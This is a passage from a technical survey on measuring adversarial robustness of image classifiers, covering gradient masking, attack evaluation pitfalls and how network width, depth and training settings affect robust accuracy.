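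The effect also occurs in text classification and does not require gradients that are exactly zero. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the outputs of a film-review classifier. This left its decisions and its clean accuracy of 89.0% unchanged, but raised its accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 17.8% to 54.4%. The attack relies on measuring how each replacement changes the classifier's confidence, and the rescaling kept that confidence near 100%. When they searched for adversarial texts on a copy with its outputs scaled back to sensible probabilities, then tried those texts on the rescaled classifier, its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

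That rescaling was deliberate, but Raina and colleagues also found a training detail that had the same effect by accident. Normalizing the gradients during training made the classifier overconfident and raised its accuracy under the attack to 47.2%. Scaling the outputs back lowered it to 18.8%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also traces subtle gradient masking to an adversarial training method that gives some examples more weight in the loss.

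### A badly chosen ε, a cap on distance, and short steps

A sweep can also hide a real trend if ε is too large or too small. Suppose a narrow network's distances to the decision boundary are spread evenly from 0 to 4/255, and a wide network's from 0 to 6/255. At ε = 3/255, their robust accuracies are 25% and 50%. At ε = 8/255, both are zero. At ε = 0.1/255, they are 97.5% and 98.3%, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

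The floor on robust accuracy matters most for standard training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a network with standard training at ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 3.5%. A sweep of similar networks at that ε would leave little room for width or depth to make a difference. If the true robust accuracies are all close to zero, the measured differences may come mostly from attack failures.

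*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) avoids floor and ceiling effects by choosing ε for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This works for comparing attacks, but comparing networks requires using the same ε for all of them, preferably at several values. A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful change to the input, can give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes such an attack to each model, because default settings often make a model look too robust.

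A similar ceiling affects average distance. If an attack tries nothing larger than some cap, it returns no distance for the images that survive. Suppose a narrow network has half its images at distance 0.5 and half at 1.5, while a wide one has half at 1 and half at 3. The true averages are 1 and 2. With a cap of 2, the wide network's measured average falls to 1.5 if a researcher records the survivors at the cap, and to 1 if the researcher drops them, which makes it look no better than the narrow network. *The Price of Robustness* is open to this error because its attacks went up to 2.0 and failed mainly on the largest models.

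Attacks that succeed can err in the other direction by finding adversarial examples farther away than necessary. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, an older attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24, while the attack introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* found 1.15. The median at least stays correct under a cap as long as the attack finds the nearest adversarial example for more than half the images.

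A simpler limit on PGD is the total distance it can move. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can change a pixel by at most 5/255. If ε is 8/255, an attack that starts from the original image never reaches the edge of the allowed region, and raising ε further has no effect. An attack that starts from a random point may have to cross the full width of the region, 2ε. The settings that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, can change a pixel by at most 0.4, but the full width is 0.6. AutoAttack's version of PGD begins with a step of 2ε, so it can cross the region in one step. Those who prefer plain PGD can tune the step size separately for each ε, as *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does.

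### Checks

Adding steps and restarts to the attack is the easiest check, but often the least informative. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. Adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. So accuracy that barely changes with more steps may still be several points too high. Even 1,000 restarts may not be enough. For a network in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy was 55.37% under PGD with 50 steps and 1,000 restarts, but 50.88% under AutoAttack. Two attacks with different losses lowered it below 51.5% from a single start.

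Changing the loss is usually a better use of computation. AutoAttack's alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio,

$$R = \frac{w - c}{a - b},$$

where c is the network's output for the correct class, w is its highest output for any wrong class, and a and b are its largest and third-largest outputs overall. Outputs of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give −2/4 = −0.5. Outputs of 500, 300 and 100 give −0.5 as well, so enlarging them has no effect on the attack.

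Croce and Hein compared losses and step rules on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best version of standard PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the ordinary loss and 50.47% with the ratio loss. Improving the step rule while keeping the ordinary loss lowered the average only to 54.00%. On the network with the vanished gradients, six versions of PGD with different step sizes and momentum all left robust accuracy at exactly 78.94%, which strongly suggests that the attack wasn't moving at all.

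The ratio needs at least three classes, so it does not work for the two-class logistic model. There, an attacker could lower the margin directly, since its gradient is plus or minus the weights at any scale. Another option is the FAB attack in AutoAttack, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB uses differences between outputs, and the paper proves that rescaling the outputs does not change its result.

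Neither remedy helps if the gradients of the outputs themselves are useless, so AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which tries random changes to the input instead of using gradients. A gradient attack has more information and should normally do better, so if Square Attack beats it, something is wrong with the gradients.

Another check is to increase ε until robust accuracy reaches zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, points out that an attack with no limit should always succeed, because it can turn the image into one of another class. An ε of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes, no network's true robust accuracy can exceed 10% at that ε. Passing this test is weak evidence that the attack is strong, because an attack may succeed at ε = 0.5 and still miss many adversarial examples at 8/255.

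A sweep should include these checks at the smallest and largest values of each setting. If AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy one point lower than PGD does for the narrowest network and ten points lower for the widest, the width trend measured by PGD is partly an artefact. Recording the typical margin alongside robust accuracy takes almost no extra computation and would show whether the outputs grew with width or training length.

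### When AutoAttack gets the trend backwards

The remaining check is an attack designed for the particular model. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show why a standard set of attacks can't replace it. They placed a small image-processing network in front of an already trained classifier and briefly trained only the small network. It hardly changed the images but made the gradients nearly useless. Their adapted attack bypassed the small network and computed adversarial examples from the classifier alone.

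They did this with CIFAR-10 classifiers that had been through adversarial training at three values of ε, and attacked all of them at 8/255. They also tested a version that picks one of three such networks at random for every prediction. The table gives the accuracy left by each attack on 500 images, in percent:

| Network and attack | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
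| Single network, gradient attacks only | 92.4 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| Single network, full AutoAttack | 41.0 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Single network, adapted attack | 15.2 | 32.6 | 43.6 |
| Random choice of three, AutoAttack with Square Attack | 90.8 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| Random choice of three, adapted attack | 18.2 | 35.6 | 45.2 |

Networks trained at a larger ε looked much more robust under the adapted attack but less robust under the gradient attacks. The gradient attacks almost always failed, so they measured little more than clean accuracy, which fell from 95.2% to 84.8% as the training ε grew. A sweep of width could be misleading in the same way. If wider networks have higher clean accuracy and the attack is failing, they will look more robust whether or not they are.

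For single networks, Square Attack restored the trend's correct direction, although the figures were still 17 to 26 points too high. Random choice made Square Attack fail too, and the trend reversed again. Few researchers would deliberately randomize the networks in a sweep, but Boytsov and colleagues note that it can happen by accident when someone leaves a network in training mode, where dropout switches off units at random.

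These results show that inspecting the architecture is not enough to rule out masking. The added network was an ordinary convolutional network, differentiable throughout, with a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. Ordinary sweeps don't add a network of this kind, so the results don't cast doubt on every AutoAttack figure.

### A different attacker, a different answer

Even a perfect attack measures robustness to only one threat model, and the best network size may change with the threat model. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. These include attacks bounded by the usual norms, small shifts in pixel position, colour shifts, elastic distortions and changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image. For each of the 180 attacks, the benchmark divides a network's robust accuracy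 by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack. A network's main score is the average of these ratios, times 100.

Their public leaderboard ranks 16 existing models, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. To isolate it, they trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers for 100 epochs, with three runs each. They repeated this for adversarial training under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and LPIPS, a distance meant to track how different two images look to a person. In each case, the two smaller architectures generally scored higher than the two larger ones. With ℓ∞ training, the larger ones scored lower despite having higher clean accuracy.

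Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack type used in training, while smaller ones generalize better to other types. Their results for each attack type only partly support this. Among the networks trained on LPIPS attacks, the smaller ones did better even against LPIPS attacks. The larger ones tended to do better only against pixel shifts and colour shifts, which none of them had trained on.

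Size may not explain the drop in score, which coincides with a change in network design. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have similar parameter counts, about 21 and 24 million, but ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use a different kind of block from ResNet-34. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in this comparison also used ten PGD steps of ε/8, which is weaker than AutoAttack and can't cross the full width of the perturbation region. The study is good evidence that a ranking under one threat model may not carry over to others, but weak evidence that small networks are better.

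The effect of training length also depended on the score used. Over 200 epochs of training a ResNet-18, the average score generally rose, but the worst-case score, a network's lowest ratio on any attack, fell. In the LPIPS-trained networks, elastic distortions caused the fall. But worst-case scores are low enough for the floor effect to matter, since the best on the leaderboard is 3.30 out of 100. With ℓ∞ training, most of the fall came in the first 50 epochs, probably because an untrained network guesses at random and so gets about 10% right under any attack.

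## Does width make networks more robust?

In most sweeps, wider networks are more robust under both standard and adversarial training. But the gain shrinks quickly as networks widen, and it has sometimes vanished or reversed when other settings were held fixed.

The case for width began with the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST they started with a tiny network, which had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled the size of every layer until the network was 16 times as wide. The number of layers stayed the same, so "capacity" here means width. The smallest networks could learn to classify accurately with standard training, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 they predicted a single class, because they lacked the capacity to resist the attack as well as classify the digits. The widest network had the same layer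 sizes as the main MNIST network, which kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in the study.

On CIFAR-10 they compared only two widths, an ordinary residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, narrow → wide | Robust accuracy (PGD, ε = 8/255) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92.7% → 95.2% | 0.8% → 3.5% | 0.0036 → 0.0037 |
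| Single-step adversarial examples | 87.4% → 90.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0115 → 0.0056 |
| PGD adversarial examples | 79.4% → 87.3% | 43.7% → 45.8% | 1.11 → 0.02 |

The last row partly supports the capacity argument. The wide network's loss on its adversarial training images was about fifty times lower, but it gained only 2.1 points on test images. The experiment therefore shows that width helps a network fit adversarial examples, but gives much weaker evidence that it makes the network robust on new images. The middle row shows that width doesn't help at all if the training attack is too weak.

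### Clean accuracy rises and stability falls

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two conditions. The network must classify an image correctly, and no allowed change to the image may alter the network's answer. They define perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is correct. A network that predicts the same class for every image, like the failed MNIST networks above, has a perturbation stability of 100%.

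They also wrote the training objective so that the two conditions appear separately:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is the extra loss an attacker can cause, multiplied by the regularization weight λ. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, one of the modified methods in Kim and colleagues' grid, replaces the loss difference with a measure of how far the attack shifts the network's output probabilities. Its λ is on a different scale and is usually set to 6.

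Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with width factors k of 1, 5 and 10. They trained each network for 100 epochs, with three runs per setting, and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The table gives their results at the usual λ for each method. The last two columns, which are calculated from the other three and do not appear in the paper, show how often the attack failed to change a correct answer and how often it left a wrong answer unchanged.

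| Method | k | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Wrong answers that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% | 91% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64% | 89% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% | 87% |
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% | 62% | 81% |
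| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 5 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% | 59% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 59% | 80% |

Under both methods, the widest network had much higher clean accuracy but lower perturbation stability than the narrowest at every value of λ that Wu and colleagues tried. Robust accuracy fell slightly from k = 5 to k = 10. They concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation, and that any advantage they have in robust accuracy comes from classifying more clean images correctly.

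That conclusion is too strong for TRADES. PGD pushes an image away from its correct label, so it tends to leave a wrong answer in place. Misclassified images therefore count as stable 80% to 90% of the time, and correctly classified ones only about 60% of the time, so a network can lose stability just by classifying more images correctly. If the widest TRADES network had kept the narrowest one's stability rates, 63% for correctly classified images and 91% for misclassified ones, and only its clean accuracy had risen, its overall stability would have been 66.9%. That is slightly below the 67.3% that Wu and colleagues measured, so higher clean accuracy accounts for the entire fall in stability. Under ordinary adversarial training, it accounts for only about a third of the fall, and an attacker could overturn the wide network's correct answers more easily, as in the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry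 and colleagues.

### Why width might cost stability

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, based on the local Lipschitz constant. This is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the input anywhere within ε of an image. If the constant is C, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most εC, so a small constant guarantees a small second term in the objective. For a fully connected network with H layers of width m, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order

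$$\sqrt{mH}.$$

The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Making the network ten times wider multiplies the bound by about 3.2.

The lemma does not prove that wider networks are less stable, since an upper bound can rise without the actual gradients changing. It also applies only to tiny attacks, because the ℓ2 limit ε must be below a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, and H⁶ alone is about 1.5 billion for a 34-layer network.

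The measurements are better evidence. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest input gradient over ten attack steps during TRADES training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. But *The Price of Robustness* points out that rescaling a network's outputs also changes its Lipschitz constant. The gradients may therefore have been larger only because the wider networks had larger outputs.

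Later theory does not support a general penalty for width either. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that width lowers average robustness in under-parameterized networks and raises it in over-parameterized ones. For regression, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) shows that very wide networks achieve the best possible rate of adversarial error if training stops early, while the error of the minimum-norm solution that fits the data exactly grows without limit.

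### A larger λ for a wider network

Wu and colleagues' most useful result came from varying λ together with width. These are the robust accuracies under TRADES, in percent, with the best λ for each width in bold:

| λ | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| 9 | **48.01** | 55.34 | 55.29 |
| 12 | 47.87 | **55.61** | 55.98 |
| 15 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 |
| 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | **56.43** |
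| 21 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 |

Widening the network from k = 1 to k = 5 adds between 6.6 and 9.1 points, whatever the λ. Only the benefit of going from k = 5 to k = 10 is uncertain. That step lowers robustness by 0.3 points at λ = 6, which is within the noise of three runs, and raises it by 1 point at λ = 18. With the best λ for each width, it adds 0.8 points.

The same reversal is stronger with ordinary adversarial training. At λ = 1, increasing the width from 5 to 10 lowers robustness by 0.75 points. With the best λ for each width, 1.75 and 2, it raises robustness by 1.4 points. The sweep stopped at λ = 2, so the widest network might have done better with a larger value.

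The small gain from width in the early CIFAR-10 result was probably due in part to a λ that was too low for the wide network. Mądry and colleagues effectively used λ = 1 in 2017, and widening their network added 2.1 points. In Wu and colleagues' networks, a tenfold widening also added 2.1 points at λ = 1, but it added 6.5 with the best λ for each width. The match between the two studies is partly luck, because their depths and training schedules differ.

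The best-known evidence that extra width can hurt, at least for TRADES, also depends on the choice of attack. The slight disadvantage of the widest TRADES network at λ = 6 appears only under PGD. Under FAB, the minimum-distance attack from AutoAttack, both networks were less accurate than under PGD, but the wider one was ahead, 52.7% to 52.1%. The wider network was also ahead under Square Attack and an attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which directly compares the outputs for correct and incorrect classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the wider network was again behind under PGD and ahead under the other three attacks.

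Under the FAB attack, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered the narrowest network's by 1.3. Under the full AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 with an adjusted λ reached 54.7% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES model of the same size. With extra unlabelled training images, doubling the width of a WRN-28-10 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0% to 61.8%.

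A researcher can also use λ to hold clean accuracy equal. *Benefits of Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* (2022) tunes λ separately for each TRADES network so that networks of different sizes have about the same clean accuracy. Among networks of equal depth, the wider ones could then reach higher robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' figures allow a similar comparison. Under TRADES, k = 5 with λ = 12 and k = 10 with λ = 21 both have a clean accuracy of about 81.7%, and the wider network is 0.5 points more robust. Under ordinary adversarial training, k = 5 with λ = 1 and k = 10 with λ = 2 both have clean accuracies between 85% and 86%, and the wider network is 4.9 points more robust. Much of that lead must come from the larger λ, but the narrower network would have lost more than two points of clean accuracy at λ = 2, so in this sense width allows stronger regularization.

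### What goes wrong when small networks set the values

Adversarial training of a wide network takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune hyperparameters on a small network and reuse the values. Wu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice for λ, which earlier researchers tuned on ResNet-18 and applied to much wider networks. For the WRN-34-10, the best λ was three times the value in the original TRADES paper, and using it added 2.25 points.

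Reusing one network's settings across a width sweep favors the size they were tuned for. Under TRADES, going from k = 1 to k = 10 appears to add 6.4 points at λ = 6 and 9.8 points at λ = 21, compared with 8.4 points when λ is tuned for each width. The first two figures correctly describe the effect at those values of λ, but only the third compares each network at its best. In the terms of Google's tuning guide, λ is a nuisance hyperparameter, and a sweep that fixes it mixes the effect of width with that of a poorly chosen λ.

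Full tuning is costly. Trying six values on the WRN-34-10 took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which they call Width Adjusted Regularization:

1. Find the best λ on a very thin network, with a width factor of 0.5 in their example.
2. Record the ratio between the clean loss and the robust term at the end of its training.
3. While training the wide network, raise λ whenever the ratio falls below that value and lower it whenever the ratio rises above it.

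This took 50 GPU hours in total for the WRN-34-10. It settled at λ = 16.4 and gave a robust accuracy of 56.46%, nearly the same as the full search. So the balance between the two terms, not λ itself, carries over from small to large networks.

Other settings have the same problem. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows that, in standard training, the best learning rate changes with width under the usual way of setting up a network. Under μP, a different rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. At a fixed learning rate, performance never got worse with width under μP, but sometimes did under the usual set-up. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews more recent work on pre-training and reports that learning rates transfer across widths mainly early in training, and that making the transfer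 last longer also requires adjusting weight decay.

Wu and colleagues started every network at a learning rate of 0.1, so even their λ-tuned comparison leaves one likely nuisance setting untuned. An older sweep in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) has the same problem. It reports a proven upper bound on each network's error under any attack within ε, so the trend doesn't depend on how strong an attack was used. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the bound fell from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94% and 4.79% as the width doubled three times, then rose to 5.27% at 16 times the starting width. Every MNIST run used the same learning rate, so these figures don't show whether the widest network did worse because of its width or because it was badly tuned.

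### Width without adversarial training

Standard training has no λ, which removes one confounder, but attack failures matter more because robustness is so low.

Mądry and colleagues had observed that "capacity alone helps": with standard training, their wider CIFAR-10 network kept 32.7% accuracy under a single-step attack, against 27.5% for the narrow one. The experiments in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) cast doubt on this. Wider networks resisted gradient attacks better but were more vulnerable to the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which runs a longer optimization to find a small successful change. The paper's explanation is that wide networks have smaller gradients, which would make the apparent benefit of width a form of gradient masking. (Wu and colleagues found larger gradients in wide networks, but theirs had been through adversarial training.)

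Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested whether attack failures explained such contradictions. They trained ten sizes of each architecture on unmodified images, varying the number of hidden units, and measured the error rate over a range of ε. They used PGD and AutoAttack, and ran automated checks for known ways in which gradient attacks fail. The larger networks were still more robust, and the checks found no failure that could explain it. The attacks may have failed in a way the checks don't cover, but these results make attack failure a less likely explanation for the general trend.

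A newer sweep, by Jonas von Berg and colleagues in *The Price of Robustness*, shows how training length can produce a false width trend even when the attacks work. They ran it to test their theorem that a network needs far more parameters than training examples to fit the data while keeping those examples far from its decision boundary. They mainly trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers and widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. They also trained convolutional networks up to width 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They used five seeds for each setting and stopped training at 99% training accuracy.

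Their measure, the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, includes test images that the network misclassifies, so it is closer to perturbation stability than to robust accuracy. Because the fully connected networks were only about 50% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, roughly half of the distances are for misclassified images.

In most of the experiments the distance grew with width, although on CIFAR-10 it levelled off. It even grew in MNIST networks built from units that output only 0 or 1, which have no useful gradients of their own. The exception was the eight-layer MNIST networks, where the average distance first fell as the networks widened from 128 units. Taken alone, those results could suggest that width makes small networks less robust.

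Von Berg and colleagues suspected that the stopping rule had skewed the comparison. The narrow networks had needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, while the widest needed two. Margins keep growing during training, so the extra epochs had given the narrow networks more time to move their boundaries away from the data. When the researchers trained every width for seven epochs, the distance rose with width across the whole range.

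The rerun shows that the stopping rule affected the trend, but it doesn't fully isolate width. The widest network now trains for five epochs after reaching 99%, and the narrowest for none. If extra epochs increase the distance, as the explanation assumes, the new rule inflates the distance for wide networks just as the old one did for narrow ones. In their other check, they kept the 99% rule and extended the widths to 16,384. The widest networks all needed about the same number of epochs, and among them the distance again increased with width. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because those networks are matched on both training length and fit.

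The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because some results are missing or capped. On CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues left out the eight-layer network of width 128 because it had not reached 99% after 400 epochs. It had trained by far the longest of its group, so if long training increases the distance, including it could have weakened the trend among the narrow networks.

The cap of 2.0 on attack size can't have created the upward trend. Von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2.0 for images that survived every attack, which makes the largest networks look less robust than they are. More than 90% of attacks succeeded at every network size. An attack that succeeds but overshoots the nearest boundary makes a network look more robust than it is, and the study didn't directly check whether overshooting grows with width.

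Differences in training and measurement could explain why these results seem to contradict the fall in stability that Wu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues trained their networks to resist attacks at one particular ε, with a penalty whose effect depended on width, and part of the fall came from counting wrong answers as stable. Von Berg and colleagues measured average distance and used no such penalty, and results from one kind of training aren't a good guide to results from the other.

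### Adding width during training

All of these sweeps fix the width before training starts. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that grows during adversarial training ends up more robust than one that starts at full width.

The experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the network's eight residual blocks started with a quarter of its usual inner width. Each growth step multiplied one block's inner width by about 1.15, so ten steps on the same block restored its usual width. New channels began with outgoing weights of zero, so a growth step gave training more weights to adjust but left the network's predictions almost unchanged at first.

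One version grew the blocks in a fixed order until the network was an ordinary ResNet-18. The full method, GRAPE, widened the block under the most pressure at each step. Ye and colleagues estimated this pressure by dividing the effective number of dimensions in the block's output on adversarial examples by the block's current inner width. Some versions also included a stabilization term that smooths the loss, mainly around vulnerable images.

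| Method | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width from the start | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Full width from the start, stabilized | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Fixed-order growth, stabilized | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, stabilized (GRAPE) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

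Stabilization alone adds 4.35 points at full width, which is most of the 5.2-point gap that Ye and colleagues highlight between GRAPE and ordinary adversarial training. They call the fixed-order result their clearest evidence that the path of growth matters, because that network ends up with the same architecture as the 51.70% one, but the two runs also differ in stabilization. Compared with the stabilized network that had full width from the start, gradual growth adds 0.47 points, or 47 of the 10,000 test images. The paper reports one figure per method, with no spread across seeds. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the spread over three runs of the same wide network was as large as 0.8 points.

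Ye and colleagues matched the arithmetic needed to classify an image with the finished network, to within about 1%, but not the compute used in training. A growing network is smaller for much of its training, so growth might save training compute even if it adds no robustness. They did not run AutoAttack, which they name as a limitation.

Guided growth without stabilization beats the ordinary network by a larger margin, 1.6 points, and uses a quarter fewer parameters. But the final networks have different shapes here, so the gain could come from growing gradually or from where the channels ended up. Training a network with the grown network's final shape at full width from the start would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

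## Does depth help, and how should a fixed budget be divided between depth and width?

Under adversarial training, deeper networks have usually been more robust than shallower networks of the same width. With the same budget, a deeper, narrower network has often been more robust than a wider, shallower one, though the advantage is only about one percentage point in the simplest comparison. The result also depends heavily on where in the network the layers are. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from adversarially trained image classifiers.

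### More layers at the same width

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran an early depth sweep on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, and added blocks to reach 638 layers. Every network trained for 110 epochs on adversarial examples alone, made with 30 PGD steps at ε = 16/255. The test attack took 2,000 steps. Both attacks were targeted, meaning they pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. A targeted attack is easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong answer, so these figures can't be compared with the usual CIFAR-10 ones. The last column is calculated from the other two.

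| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with standard training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks deep enough for ordinary classification are still too shallow for adversarial training, because adversarial examples are harder to fit.

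But the extra layers also raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, by 3.3 points between 152 and 338 layers. Robust accuracy stayed at 68% or 69% of clean accuracy throughout. If ResNet-638 had kept ResNet-152's ratio of robust to clean accuracy, its robust accuracy would have been 45.7%, so about 3.5 points of its 4.5-point gain correspond to higher clean accuracy. Clean accuracy may therefore mediate the effect of depth on robustness, as it may for width.

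The trend doesn't seem to depend on the attack's length. ResNet-638 led ResNet-152 by 4.8 points under a ten-step attack, close to the 4.5 under 2,000 steps. The small differences between neighbouring depths are less certain, because the paper gives only one figure per depth and changing the batch size alone moved ResNet-152's robust accuracy by up to 1.1 points.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied depth and width together on CIFAR-10. They gave each of twelve wide residual networks up to 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. They then attacked it with two versions of PGD from AutoAttack and a further attack that targets the wrong classes in turn. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 8/255, in percent:

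| Layers | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 |

Going from 28 to 46 layers added 1.2 points on average and multiplied the parameter count by about 1.8. Doubling the width from k = 10 to k = 20 added 1.3 points but multiplied the parameter count by four. Depth therefore added about 1.4 points per doubling of the parameter count, and width about 0.7. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, these figures were about 1.2 and 0.9.

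The grid is not perfectly regular. WRN-34-15, for example, scored 0.7 points below the shallower WRN-28-15. Some irregularity is expected, since ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a spread of ±0.23 points and every other entry is the better of two runs.

*Concave Certificates*, a newer paper, trained fully connected networks of depth 2, 4 and 6 on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with depth. This is limited evidence on whether deeper networks overfit more, and it doesn't show whether depth raises robust accuracy.

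### The same budget, spent two ways

In the grid of Gowal and colleagues, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have nearly the same number of parameters (about 146 million) and training time (about five hours). The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was more robust by 0.96 points, or by 0.66 with the extra data.

If large networks vary between runs as much as WRN-28-10 did, the difference between two single networks has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so a lead of 0.96 points is unlikely to be chance. But that lead comes from only one pair. The closest to a second pair is WRN-46-10 and WRN-28-15, where the result is less clear. WRN-46-10, which has about a fifth fewer parameters, was 0.2 points ahead without extra data and 0.4 points behind with it.

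The wide network may also have been at a disadvantage, because Gowal and colleagues in effect used λ = 1 for both shapes, a value that Wu and colleagues found too low for wide networks.

### Where the layers go

A wide residual network has three groups of layers, usually called stages, that work at different resolutions. On CIFAR-10, the first stage works at the full 32 × 32 resolution, the second at 16 × 16 and the third at 8 × 8. In WRN-34-10, each stage has five blocks of two layers, with 160 channels in the first stage, 320 in the second and 640 in the third.

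A layer with c channels in and c channels out has 9c² weights in its 3 × 3 filters, so a block has about 0.46 million weights in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. The third stage therefore holds about three quarters of the parameters. Each later stage has four times as many weights per block but applies them at a quarter as many positions, so a block needs the same amount of arithmetic in any stage. Moving a block from the last stage to the first removes almost seven million parameters but doesn't change the amount of computation, so a fixed parameter budget is different from a fixed compute budget.

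In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the placement of blocks within a network affects its robustness. They varied the number of blocks in each of WRN-34-10's three stages, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 per stage. They trained all 125 combinations adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Robust accuracy differed by about six percentage points among the networks with about 20 million parameters.

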